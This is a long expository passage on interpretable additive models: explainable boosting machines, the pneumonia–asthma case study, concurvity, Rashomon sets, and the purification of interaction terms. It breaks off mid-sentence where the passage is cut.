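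A tree with two to four leaves divides a feature's range into two to four intervals and assigns each a constant. The sum of hundreds of such trees is a finely stepped curve. The best results came from training 100 small trees at each step, each on a different random resample of the data, and averaging them. Larger trees soon began to fit noise. Backfitting was also unstable with yes-or-no outcomes, and some runs diverged or failed to stop.

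### Where each curve has its zero

The formula doesn't fix the height of each curve. As *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains, one can add any amount to one curve and subtract it from b, or from another curve, without changing any prediction. The usual convention is to make each curve average zero over the training data by subtracting its mean and adding that mean to b.

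After centring, each contribution is relative to the feature's average contribution. For a straight line, this gives the formula w(x − μ) from linear models, which is zero at the feature's average value. A bent curve may be zero at a different value. Suppose half the patients are 40 and half are 80, and that before centring the curve is at 0 up to age 60 and reaches 4 at 80. The average contribution is 2, so after centring a patient aged 60, the average age, gets −2.

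In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) give modularity as a practical reason for centring. Someone can delete a centred curve without changing the average prediction. Without its age curve, the eight-patient model predicts 4 days for those who walked in and 6 for those who came by ambulance, and the average is still 5.

This guarantee is only approximate for probabilities, although the paper states it without qualification. Suppose b is −2.2 and one term adds 1 to the log odds of half the patients and subtracts 1 from the other half. The average log odds are −2.2 with or without the term, but the average predicted risk is 13.5% with it and 10% without it. The error is small for small terms, and most of the terms in that paper are smaller than the one in this example.

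### What the curves gain and what they miss

Lou and colleagues tested the methods on five real regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, and six classification datasets, where it is a yes or no. To average across datasets, they divided each error by that of an additive model with splines. The last column below gives the plain error rate on Letter, one of the classification datasets.

| | Regression | Classification | Letter |
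|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic model | 1.68 | 1.22 | 27.5% |
| Additive model with splines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 17.5% |
| Best additive model with trees | 0.95 | 0.94 | 17.2% |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.80 | 6.2% |

A random forest averages many large trees that use all the features at once, so its features have no separate contributions. In these average results, the best additive model is much closer to the forest than to the linear model, which was the paper's main argument for additive models.

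However, the averages depend heavily on a few datasets, and the 1.68 comes almost entirely from two of the five regression problems. The linear model's error was about 3.5 times that of the splines on a dataset about the state of multi-user computers, and about 1.8 times on the concrete data. On the other three, the linear model's error was at most about 4% higher, so curves hardly helped there.

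The forest's lead in classification depends heavily on the Letter dataset. Without it, the averages would be about 0.93 for the additive model and 0.89 for the forest. The task in Letter is to tell whether a printed character belongs to the first or second half of the alphabet from measurements of its shape. The letters from A to M have no shape in common, so a single measurement probably reveals little unless it is combined with others, which an additive model can't do. On synthetic data that were a sum of six curves, the forest did far worse, with an error of 0.55 against the additive model's 0.03.

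Splines also produce smoother, more pleasing curves than trees do, but Lou and colleagues argue that they miss real structure, since water freezes at a definite temperature and loan officers use cut-offs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues nearly the opposite, that the curves of modern additive models are too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known in the field. Both can be right, because a jagged curve may predict better even if the reader can't tell which of its steps are real.

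### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the team decided against using them on patients because a less accurate model, made of readable rules, had learned the asthma pattern that Lipton later used as an example.

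The aggressive treatment behind the pattern usually meant sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and see a doctor sooner.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it. But they worried about patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment, which could lead the network to treat pregnancy as protective. The team used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see and change the asthma weight.

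Caruana and colleagues returned to these records two decades later with additive models. The data cover 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each, and 10.9% of the patients died. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The readmission column belongs to a second study, described below.

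| | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model plus pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The paper's headline score of 0.857 for pneumonia comes from the version with ten pairwise terms, each a function of two features together. The purely additive model came second with 0.854. The scores of all the models compared differ by less than 0.015, so the argument for this model is mostly about what its graphs showed.

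The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Ignoring the pairwise terms, an 86-year-old therefore has about 1.9 times the odds of death of a 40-year-old with the same other features. When the researchers replaced each measurement with bands chosen by medical experts, such as 18–39 and 40–54 for age, the AUC dropped by about 0.01. The age curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a dip after 100. The researchers suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and they attribute the dip to having very few patients that old.

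Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Because the feature has only two values, a person can easily fix the model by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s team had missed. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before changing either term.

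The heart-rate curve had a strange shape, high at both ends and flat from 40 to 120. The researchers checked the data and found no patients in that range. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal and recorded them as 0, which is the value for 91% of patients. The flat stretch therefore connects two groups of sick patients across a gap with no data, and the model's prediction would be meaningless if a hospital entered a true heart rate of 70. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, is also 0 for most patients, and the model predicts a low risk for them, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

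Testing on the old records could not have revealed these problems and can't confirm that a repair works. Asthmatics survived more often in those records, so a model that gives them a higher risk should score worse on them. Caruana and colleagues report no accuracy figure for a repaired model, and the case for the repair depends on medical knowledge about what would happen to untreated asthmatics.

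Whether the unedited model is wrong also depends on what it is for. In Caruana's example, an insurer setting aside money for future care should keep the asthma term, because asthmatics will still receive the treatment that makes them cheaper to insure against death.

### Four thousand curves

The second study in the 2015 paper predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of going home. It uses 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing, with 3,956 features per patient, including test results, medicines and past visits. The fitted model has 4,456 terms and did clearly better than logistic regression and about as well as boosted trees.

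There are too many graphs for anyone to read, so the paper looks at three patients and sorts the terms by how much each one added to that patient's log odds. This sorting always works in an additive model, because a patient sits at one point on each curve and gets one number from it.

Patient 2 had a predicted risk of 93%. The six largest contributions came from medicines: three that treat cancer or accompany cancer drugs, two steroids and a treatment for nausea. To a doctor, this combination suggests aggressive chemotherapy that may not be working. The contributions were 0.33, 0.31, 0.25, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.18, which add up to 1.53. The paper says that these terms "triple the odds" of readmission, but they multiply the odds by e^1.53, or about 4.6.

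The top six terms also explain less of the prediction than the list suggests. About 9% of all patients return within 30 days, which is roughly −2.3 in log odds, and a risk of 93% is about +2.5. The terms for patient 2 must therefore add up to nearly 5 points. The top six supply about a third of that, and the rest comes from thousands of other terms, most of them tiny. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain the prediction. They estimate that fewer than a hundred usually matter for a given patient, but that is still a lot to read at a bedside.

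For patient 1, four of the top six terms are counts of hospital stays: 40 ever, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. Each shorter period lies inside the longer ones, so the 4 most recent stays are counted in all four terms. Together these terms add 1.11 to the log odds. That total is easy to explain, but its division among four overlapping counts is much harder to interpret.

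The paper concludes that people can fully understand the model's predictions for single patients and the model as a whole. The evidence supports the claim about single patients much better. The model's predictions split into separate contributions however many terms it has, but with 4,456 terms it is far too large for a person to simulate. One response is to prune terms. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) cuts a model of patients with the nerve disease ALS from hundreds of terms to 19, though most of the important remaining terms involve pairs of features.

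### Does deleting a term delete its influence?

Whether removing asthma from the model fixes the problem depends on the other features, and on whether someone deletes the asthma term after training or removes the feature from the data before training.

Suppose that in a hospital's records, asthma is associated with a 6-percentage-point lower risk of death, while wheezing makes no difference of its own. Asthma affects 40% of patients who wheeze and 5% of those who don't. A model trained on both features gives asthma a contribution of −6 points and wheezing 0. If an editor deletes the asthma term, the model no longer predicts a lower risk for asthmatics. But if the hospital removes the asthma column and retrains the model, wheezing becomes a proxy for asthma and gets a false contribution of −6 × (0.40 − 0.05) = −2.1 points. The model still underestimates the risk for asthmatics, and the error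 is harder to spot because there is no asthma term.

This is why Caruana advises against removing such features from the data. He gives the same advice for race and gender. He recommends keeping the sensitive feature during training, so that its own term captures the pattern, and then editing that term.

The method is less reliable when features are nearly copies of each other, because the pattern behind a deleted term may survive in the terms that remain. If the records also list inhaler prescriptions, and almost every asthmatic has one, the data hardly determine how the 6 points divide between the two features. (Statisticians call this concurvity, which the next section covers.) The model might give 3 points to each. Deleting the asthma term would then leave most asthmatics with a risk that is still 3 points too low. The real pneumonia data include asthma, chronic lung disease and wheezing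 as separate features, so anyone editing a model trained on them would have to look at all three.

Setting a term to zero may also be the wrong correction. If untreated asthmatics are in greater danger than other patients, the asthma term should be positive. The records don't show how large it should be, because hospitals treated asthmatics, so whoever redraws the curve has to estimate it from other evidence.

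Software can at least show someone editing a curve which cases the edit will affect. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool that lets the user select part of a curve and see how the patients or houses in that part differ on every other feature. In a model of house prices, for example, editing the curve for high-quality houses mainly changes the predictions for newer ones.

An edit also needs a correct diagnosis, which the curve alone may not reveal. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses an additive model with pairwise terms to find overshooting tops, the domes that strong thunderstorms push up above the surrounding cloud, in satellite images. The brightness curve had an odd spike at low values. The researchers first thought the model was picking up shadows, but they found a different cause when they went back to the images. They then redrew two of the three single-feature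 curves by hand.

### Explainable boosting machines and neural additive models

The method of Lou, Caruana and their colleagues is now best known as the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, and is available in the free software library InterpretML. An EBM boosts small trees cyclically, averages over resamples and, by default, adds selected pairwise terms. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which concerns ground that slides sideways in earthquakes, gives a small example of reading one. For a case with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0.5, the two curves contribute −0.36 and 0.13, and the pairwise term contributes 0.25. These add up to 0.02, so the case's score is almost equal to the intercept, although each part has a visible effect.

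Agarwal and colleagues applied neural additive models to card fraud. In these models, each curve comes from its own small network, and all the networks are trained at the same time, whereas an EBM takes the features in turn. A variant, the neural basis model, uses fewer parameters because all the features share one network. This network produces, say, 100 basic curves, and each feature's own curve is a weighted mixture of them.

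Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, compared these models on six classification datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. On the guillermo dataset, accuracy was 72.0% for logistic regression, 74.4% for an EBM without pairwise terms, 77.1% for a neural additive model and 82.0% for XGBoost, which uses boosted trees with no additive restriction. But on Epsilon and Gisette, logistic regression beat every other model in the paper's table. With thousands of features, straight lines may already be flexible enough, and curves add more ways to fit noise.

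The same paper tested how much accuracy a model loses when it uses fewer features. Its version of the neural additive model picks a fixed number of features during training. On small pictures of clothing, where each of the 784 pixels is a feature, 500 curves gave 86.0% accuracy and 50 curves gave 82.0%, compared with 91.0% for an ordinary neural network. Images are an unpromising case for additive models because the brightness of a single pixel is weak evidence of whether the picture shows a shirt or a shoe.

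### Accuracy in current comparisons

EBMs now have the best record among interpretable methods. In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, they ranked first on the 137 regression datasets, ahead of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The difference in raw scores between the two was not statistically significant. EBMs also had a slight lead on the 79 classification datasets, where most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

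Koike compared EBMs with and without pairwise terms on six datasets, which shows how much accuracy comes from the separate curves. On census data about income, the curves accounted for nearly all the gain over logistic regression. The AUC was 0.907 for logistic regression, 0.928 for an EBM with single-feature curves only, and 0.929 with pairs added. Pairs mattered much more for predicting hourly bicycle hire, where the typical error was 141.9 bicycles for a linear model, 99.8 for the EBM without pairs and 49.4 with them. Even a single decision tree, at 58.6, beat the purely additive model. Pairs presumably help here because the hour of the day affects hire differently on weekdays, when people commute, than at weekends.

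*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader ranking, comparing 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. It uses Elo ratings, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1000. A model with a 400-point lead should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. The EBM scored 1202 with default settings and 1292 after tuning and combining several versions. The default EBM should therefore beat the default forest about three times in four, which reverses the order that Lou and colleagues found in 2012. Pairwise terms are probably part of the reason. The best single model scored 1569 and should beat the tuned EBM about five times in six. Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win, so they don't show how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing an EBM.

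Since then, tabular foundation models have pulled further ahead. These are large neural networks trained in advance, mostly on millions of artificial tables. A user supplies a table of past cases with known outcomes, and the network predicts new cases without further training. In the TabArena standings that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported at the end of October 2026, Kumo-Tabular had 1,957 points and TabPFN-3.5 had 1,859. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' own report, gives 1,866 for the latter. Ratings depend on the pool of entries, which had grown to 99 by then, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the EBM's 2025 rating of 1,292. But the forest's rating is still fixed at 1,000, and the top model's margin over it has grown from under 600 points to more than 900.

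These networks do not separate the contributions of their features. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), a case study in healthcare, cites four papers from 2026 which found that an earlier version, TabPFN v2, has no interpretability mechanism of its own and relies entirely on post-hoc tools. A hospital that chose such a model for pneumonia would be in roughly the same position as the 1990s team with its neural networks. It would get better predictions but have no asthma term to inspect.

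Some researchers are trying to get the benefit of pretraining while keeping a separate curve for each feature. GAMformer (2024) is a foundation model that outputs a set of shape functions, so it fits a whole additive model in one pass, without backfitting or boosting. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the additive model and uses a foundation model only to suggest which pairs of features to include.

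## Different sets of contributions that fit the same data

An additive model's prediction depends only on the sum of its contributions, and the training data record only outcomes, not the separate contributions. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the stated constraints allow only one way of dividing the sum. The curves of an additive model can be unidentifiable even when the model predicts well.

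The mildest failure is the constant that can move from one curve to another, and centring the curves fixes it.

### Concurvity

Centring doesn't help when the features carry overlapping information. Suppose a hospital takes each patient's temperature twice, in the ear and under the tongue, and records the readings as x₁ and x₂ degrees above 37. The two are nearly always within a tenth of a degree of each other. Three models of the extra days in hospital are then almost impossible to tell apart:

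| Model | Patient with readings 1.0 and 1.1 | Apparent story |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2.0 days | Only the ear reading matters |
| 2x₂ | 2.2 days | Only the tongue reading matters |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2.1 days | Both matter equally |

The model 10x₁ − 8x₂ belongs to the same family, and it makes a higher tongue reading appear to shorten the stay. It predicts 1.2 days for this patient, so precise data could rule it out, but noisy data might not. The models clearly disagree only about patients whose two readings differ. For readings of 1 and 3, the first three models predict 2, 6 and 4 days.

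The general name for this problem is concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define it as the case in which some function of one feature is approximately a sum of functions of the others:

h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

The functions must not be constants, or the definition would be trivial. Given any model that fits, one can add Δ × h₁ to the first curve and subtract Δ × h₂, Δ × h₃ and so on from the others. The changes nearly cancel for every case in the data, whatever the value of Δ. In the temperature example, h₁ and h₂ are the readings themselves. Starting from x₁ + x₂, a Δ of 1 gives 2x₁, a Δ of −1 gives 2x₂, and a Δ of 9 gives 10x₁ − 8x₂.

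A table of correlations between features can miss concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is normally distributed around zero and x₂ is its absolute value. Their correlation is zero, but an additive model can apply a V-shaped function to x₁ and reproduce x₂ exactly.

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish two sources of the problem. Population concurvity exists in the world itself, as when two thermometers always agree, so more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. Empirical concurvity comes from a model that is too flexible for its sample, and more data can remove it. If every patient in a small dataset has a different age, for example, a wiggly enough age curve can reproduce the contributions of any other feature, even one unrelated to age.

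The same paper proves a limit on the error that partial overlap can cause when a model has two inputs with additive effects. Let ρ be the highest possible correlation between a function of one input and a function of the other. The mean squared error in either contribution is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of the whole prediction, excluding unavoidable noise. This factor is about 5 when ρ is 0.9 and 50 when ρ is 0.99. This is a worst case, but it explains how a model can predict accurately and still get the individual contributions badly wrong.

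### An experiment with seven variables

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data from a 2022 study by Kovács, where the true formula is known. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the rest follow from them:

- X₄ = X₂³ + X₃² + noise
- X₅ = X₃² + noise
- X₆ = X₂² + X₄² + noise
- X₇ = X₁ × X₂ + noise
- Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the features and 0.5 in the outcome Y. The researchers trained neural additive models on three sets of features, five times each.

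| Features | Test error |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.5281 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.5387 |

Because of the noise in Y, no model's expected error could be below about 0.5, so all three are close to the best possible. Replacing X₅ with X₃ raised the error by about 0.01, roughly the variation between training runs. The swap works because X₅ is nearly X₃², so X₅³ is nearly X₃⁶. For example, when X₃ is 0.8, X₅ is about 0.64 and both expressions give about 0.26. But the curves are different, and someone reading the last model would not learn about X₅.

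Both small models also reflect real dependencies. Y depends directly on X₅, but X₅ depends on X₃, so changing X₃ would change Y. Readers can't tell from the test error which of these facts they need.

The researchers picked these subsets themselves, so the experiment proves that rival models exist but doesn't show that ordinary training would arrive at different ones. Siems and colleagues had already trained models on all seven features of the same data. In their best ordinary model, X₄ and X₂, which don't appear in the formula for Y, both ranked above X₅ in importance, measured by the average size of a feature's contribution.

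### Penalising correlated curves

The remedy that Siems and colleagues propose is to make correlated contributions costly during training. It works with any additive model whose curves a computer can adjust by small steps, such as a neural additive model:

1. Run a batch of training cases through the model and record what each feature contributes to each case.
2. For every pair of features, compute the correlation between their two lists of contributions.
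3. Drop the minus signs and average over all pairs, which gives a number R between 0 and 1. Dropping the signs matters because curves that cancel each other have a negative correlation.
4. Multiply R by a chosen strength λ, add the result to the prediction error, and adjust all the curves to reduce the total.

If contributions are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. They can therefore cancel out only if each is constant, which rules out concurvity among the fitted curves. Different sets of uncorrelated contributions can still fit the same data, however. With two identical thermometers, 2x₁ alone and 2x₂ alone both satisfy the constraint and give the same predictions. In a test with identical features, the penalised models tended to settle on one of the two, with no preference for either. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 1, they more often picked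 the feature that determined the outcome.

On the seven-variable data, the penalty cut R from 0.22 to 0.03 and moved X₅ up to third place, behind X₁ and X₆, so the top three features were correct. The share of variance explained fell slightly, from 80.8% to 79.3%. However, X₂ still had an importance of 0.070, compared with 0.088 for X₅, so a reader who didn't know the formula would have had little reason to single out the top three. A lasso-style penalty separated X₅ (0.037) more clearly from the next feature (0.009), but left R at 0.21.

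The main test on real data used house prices in California, with 60 random starting points for each setting. The penalty raised the typical error from about 0.58 to 0.64 and made the importance of each feature vary less between runs. The curves for population and number of households, which had largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, became nearly flat. But for some correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters across runs, so a single run with the penalty may look clear but give a different answer from the next.

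Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the outcome is x + x². A model could assign x to the first feature and x² to the second. These contributions have zero correlation, so the penalty is zero, but swapping them would fit the data equally well. Siems and colleagues noticed such a dependence in their own test with identical features. Zhang and colleagues found it again in a test with two strongly correlated features, and suggest penalizing dependence of any form. Their test function includes the minimum of the two features, which no additive model can represent exactly, so dependence is only part of the reason the model's curves are hard to read.

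A further objection is that the true contributions may be correlated. If the risk of a disease is x₁ + x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.9, the correct contributions have the same correlation, so the penalty counts against the correct model. Pfeuffer and colleagues make this point about brain scans and age. Ageing changes the brain, and those changes may themselves raise the risk of disease. Removing everything in the scan's contribution that age could predict also removes this part of the scan's effect. What remains is what the scan adds beyond what one would expect at that age. That can be a sensible thing to measure, but the person who sets λ may not realise that they have chosen to measure it.

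Their own method allows effects to remain correlated and instead limits the model's flexibility. It trains a network on one part of the data, then refits only the last layer on another part, with age as a separate term. In simulations, it recovered the scan's effect from smaller samples than the rival methods needed. It failed, as the theory predicts, when the other variable could be predicted perfectly from the image.

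### Curves that depend on the fitting method

The choice of algorithm can also change the curves. In the concrete data that Lou and colleagues used in 2012, the spline and tree models give different slopes for parts of the curves for coarse and fine aggregate (roughly, gravel and sand). An engineer could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the effect of adding more of one. Accuracy gives some reason to prefer the trees, whose typical error was 4.93, compared with 5.67 for the splines.

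Additive models fitted in different ways often predict about equally well. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of fitting them on ten classification datasets. Four of these methods had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%: EBMs, single-split trees fitted with XGBoost, splines, and the fused lasso, which favours flat curves with few jumps.

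Their curves could still conflict on important questions. One dataset records whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended. A spline model showed a strong effect of race and a variant of the EBM showed almost none, though their AUCs were nearly equal (74.3% and 74.5%). At each step, the variant updates the curve of the most useful feature instead of taking the features in turn, so weaker features get little weight if stronger ones can stand in for them. Someone auditing the data for racial bias might wrongly conclude from the variant's flat race curve that there was none.

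The sparse variant also tended to do worse on small groups. On census income data, its loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". The figures for the defendants are less reliable because some groups have only 11 or 31 people.

In data from intensive care, the EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers, and they criticize the splines for smoothing the dips away. Their next experiment weakens this explanation. They generated new outcomes from a fitted model's curves and checked how well each algorithm recovered those curves. Each algorithm did best on data from its own kind of model. When the true blood pressure curve was a smooth spline, the tree methods still produced a jump at 225 and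 a drop at 175.

The paper recommends tree-based methods based on a combined ranking of six properties, including accuracy and the detection of such anomalies. But for recovering known curves in the worst case, the EBM scored 38 out of 100, barely above the splines at 35, while XGBoost scored 52 and the fused lasso 54. I think all of these scores are too low to reassure someone who wants to learn from the curves.

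*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) reports better agreement. Three methods based on neural networks and one based on trees gave similar curves for California house prices where data were plentiful, and differed mainly at extreme values. Di Cecco concludes that if two methods disagree where data are dense, at least one has not finished training. This is too strong, because concurvity allows two fully trained models to disagree anywhere. Di Cecco also concedes that for strongly correlated features, such as average rooms and average bedrooms, the agreement may partly reflect a shared preference for smooth curves.

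### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many models can predict almost equally well while describing the data differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Concurvity is one cause, but a small dataset or a rare feature value can also produce the effect.

Researchers now try to describe the whole Rashomon set, which is the set of models whose loss is below a chosen limit, instead of picking one good model. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, mostly set the limit at 1% above the lowest loss they found. Their curves are made of flat steps, so each model is a list of step heights. If the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the heights, and the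 good models fill a region that an ellipsoid approximates well. For the two thermometers, the region would be a long, thin ellipse around the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two readings, because the data constrain the sum of the weights much more tightly than their difference.

Such a set can show which parts of a curve to take seriously. One intensive-care model had a sudden dip in risk at about 330 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Of 10,000 models sampled from the set, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others jumped upward. Zhong and colleagues say that only about one patient in 8,000 falls in that step, so its height hardly affects the loss. Chang and colleagues had attributed a drop at 332 in the same data to missing values filled in with the average. They say that healthier patients usually go unmeasured, so the group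 with filled-in values ought to be large. The two papers may be describing neighbouring steps.

### Choosing one model or reporting the range

One response to the Rashomon effect is to add a constraint that selects a single model. This is reasonable when the constraint expresses knowledge that isn't in the data. A doctor may know that risk can't fall as a certain measurement rises. Zhong and colleagues can search the set of models that fit well for one with such a curve in a fraction of a second, or find the good model nearest to one that a user has drawn. In a diabetes model, a user who wanted to remove a jump in the blood pressure curve could make it much smaller, but couldn't remove it completely without leaving the set. Constraints chosen for tidiness, such as few features or uncorrelated curves, also produce one model, but they give no reason to believe its explanation over those of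 the other models.

The alternative is to report how much each feature's importance varies across the set. In the diabetes data, glucose was important even in the model that relied on it least, which is much better evidence of its importance than one model's ranking. Zhang and colleagues prefer to give experts several models for understanding the data, but accept that a single identifiable model may be enough for automating decisions, where predictable behaviour matters most. This fits Räz's distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world with it, because the contributions in a deployed model are definite even if the data would have supported others.

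Reporting a range has become more practical, at least for small decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from small collections of trees with those from about 10,000. On a bank dataset, the rank correlation with the larger collection's ranking was −0.22 for the single best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. Computing a full Rashomon set still takes a lot of memory and time, even for small trees, but Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, recover almost all of it with a small fraction of both.

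The range of importance values also depends on which kinds of model are included. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) found that two features about prior offences ranged from unimportant to most important across near-optimal decision trees. For one of them, most trees gave an importance near 0 or near 1. With other kinds of model included, most of the values lay between 0.25 and 0.6.

Ranges for single features can also mislead. Every good model uses at least one of the two thermometers, but because each one's weight could be anything from 0 to 2, a reader might conclude that neither is needed. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) reports a similar pair in a set of sparse linear models, where feature 599 appears in place of feature 600 and the two get similar importance scores. As Di Cecco notes, the data determine the sum of two such contributions well, even when they can't determine each one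 separately. For the thermometers, the defensible report is a joint temperature contribution of about two days per degree, with no claim about how to divide it.

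## Features that act together, and how credit is shared between them

Two thermometers are hard to tell apart because their readings almost never differ. Contributions can also be inseparable when data are plentiful and the formula is in plain view, because the features act together. The smallest example multiplies two features that are each 0 or 1:

f = x₁ × x₂

Suppose a hospital uses this rule to warn about two medicines that are dangerous only in combination. Each input is 1 if the patient takes that medicine and 0 otherwise. Starting medicine 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if the patient already takes medicine 2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. As with the decision tree for hospital stays, no sum of two curves, one for each medicine, can reproduce the rule. This is an interaction, an effect of two or more features together that is not the sum of their separate effects.

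Whether two features interact can depend on the scale of the output. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) discusses the product of two positive numbers, which contains an interaction, although its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, is purely additive. Likewise, the smoking model's two features added up in log odds but not in probability.

### Single effects and joint effects

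Functional ANOVA (the letters stand for "analysis of variance") splits any function into an average, an effect for each single feature and an effect for each group of features. With two features, the formula is

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for computing the effect of each group of features. The method averages the output over all the features outside the group, then subtracts the effects of every smaller group inside it.

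Suppose a patient takes both medicines, so the output is 1, and other patients take each medicine independently with probability 0.5. A quarter of them take both, so the average output f₀ is 0.25. Among patients on medicine 1, the average output is 0.5, so the single effect of medicine 1 is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The single effect of medicine 2 is also 0.25. The joint effect is the remainder, 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25.

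These figures change if the medicines are more common or rarer:

| Share of patients on each medicine | 50% | 90% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Effect of medicine 1 alone | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Effect of medicine 2 alone | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Joint effect | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three columns use the same rule and the same patient, but the interaction accounts for almost none of the output in the second column and most of it in the third. The split therefore depends on both the rule and the population.

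In a linear model, changing the reference population also changes the contributions, but not the difference between two patients' contributions. Here it changes that difference too. The single effect of medicine 1 is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.1 higher for someone who takes it than for someone who doesn't, depending on the column, because the difference equals the share of patients on medicine 2.

### Additive models with pairs

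A modest way to handle interactions is to add a limited number of two-feature terms to an additive model:

g(E[y]) = b + (a curve for each feature) + (a surface for each chosen pair)

A GA2M is an additive model that also includes terms for pairs of features, and explainable boosting machines have this form by default. The main difficulty is choosing which pairs to include. The features of the hospital readmission model form about 7.8 million pairs, but the model could include only 500 of them.

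Zhang and colleagues describe the usual method, called FAST, which Lou, Caruana and others published in 2013. It fits all the single-feature curves first and then adds pairs one at a time, each time taking the pair that most reduces the remaining error. The small decision tree for hospital stays shows what such an error looks like. If its four groups are equally large, the best additive model starts from 4.5 days, adds or subtracts 2 for age, and adds or subtracts 1.5 for the manner of arrival:

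| | Stay | Additive prediction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, ambulance | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Over 65, walked in | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 65 or under, ambulance | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 65 or under, walked in | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The errors average zero for each age group and for each manner of arrival, so no change to either single-feature term can reduce them. Adding a term for the pair removes them completely.

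A reader can inspect a two-feature term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. Each map still gives one number per patient, as each curve does. But the curve for age no longer gives the whole effect of age. To see what ten more years would add, the reader has to check the age curve and every map with age on an axis.

### Purification

Pairs also bring back the problem that contributions can move between terms. A surface for two features can contain any curve for either of them, so part of a curve can shift into the surface without changing a single prediction. Lengerich and colleagues show how misleading this can be with 0/1 features. The medicine rule is x₁ × x₂, which suggests that neither medicine matters alone and that the combination adds 1. An equally correct formula is

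x₁ + x₂ − (1 if the patient takes at least one medicine)

Now each medicine seems to add 1 on its own, and the pair term seems to lower the output. The formulas give the same output for every patient.

Their remedy is to give single features everything that single features can explain, and to leave only the remainder in the pair term. They call this purification, and the result is the functional ANOVA. For a pair of features, the algorithm works as follows:

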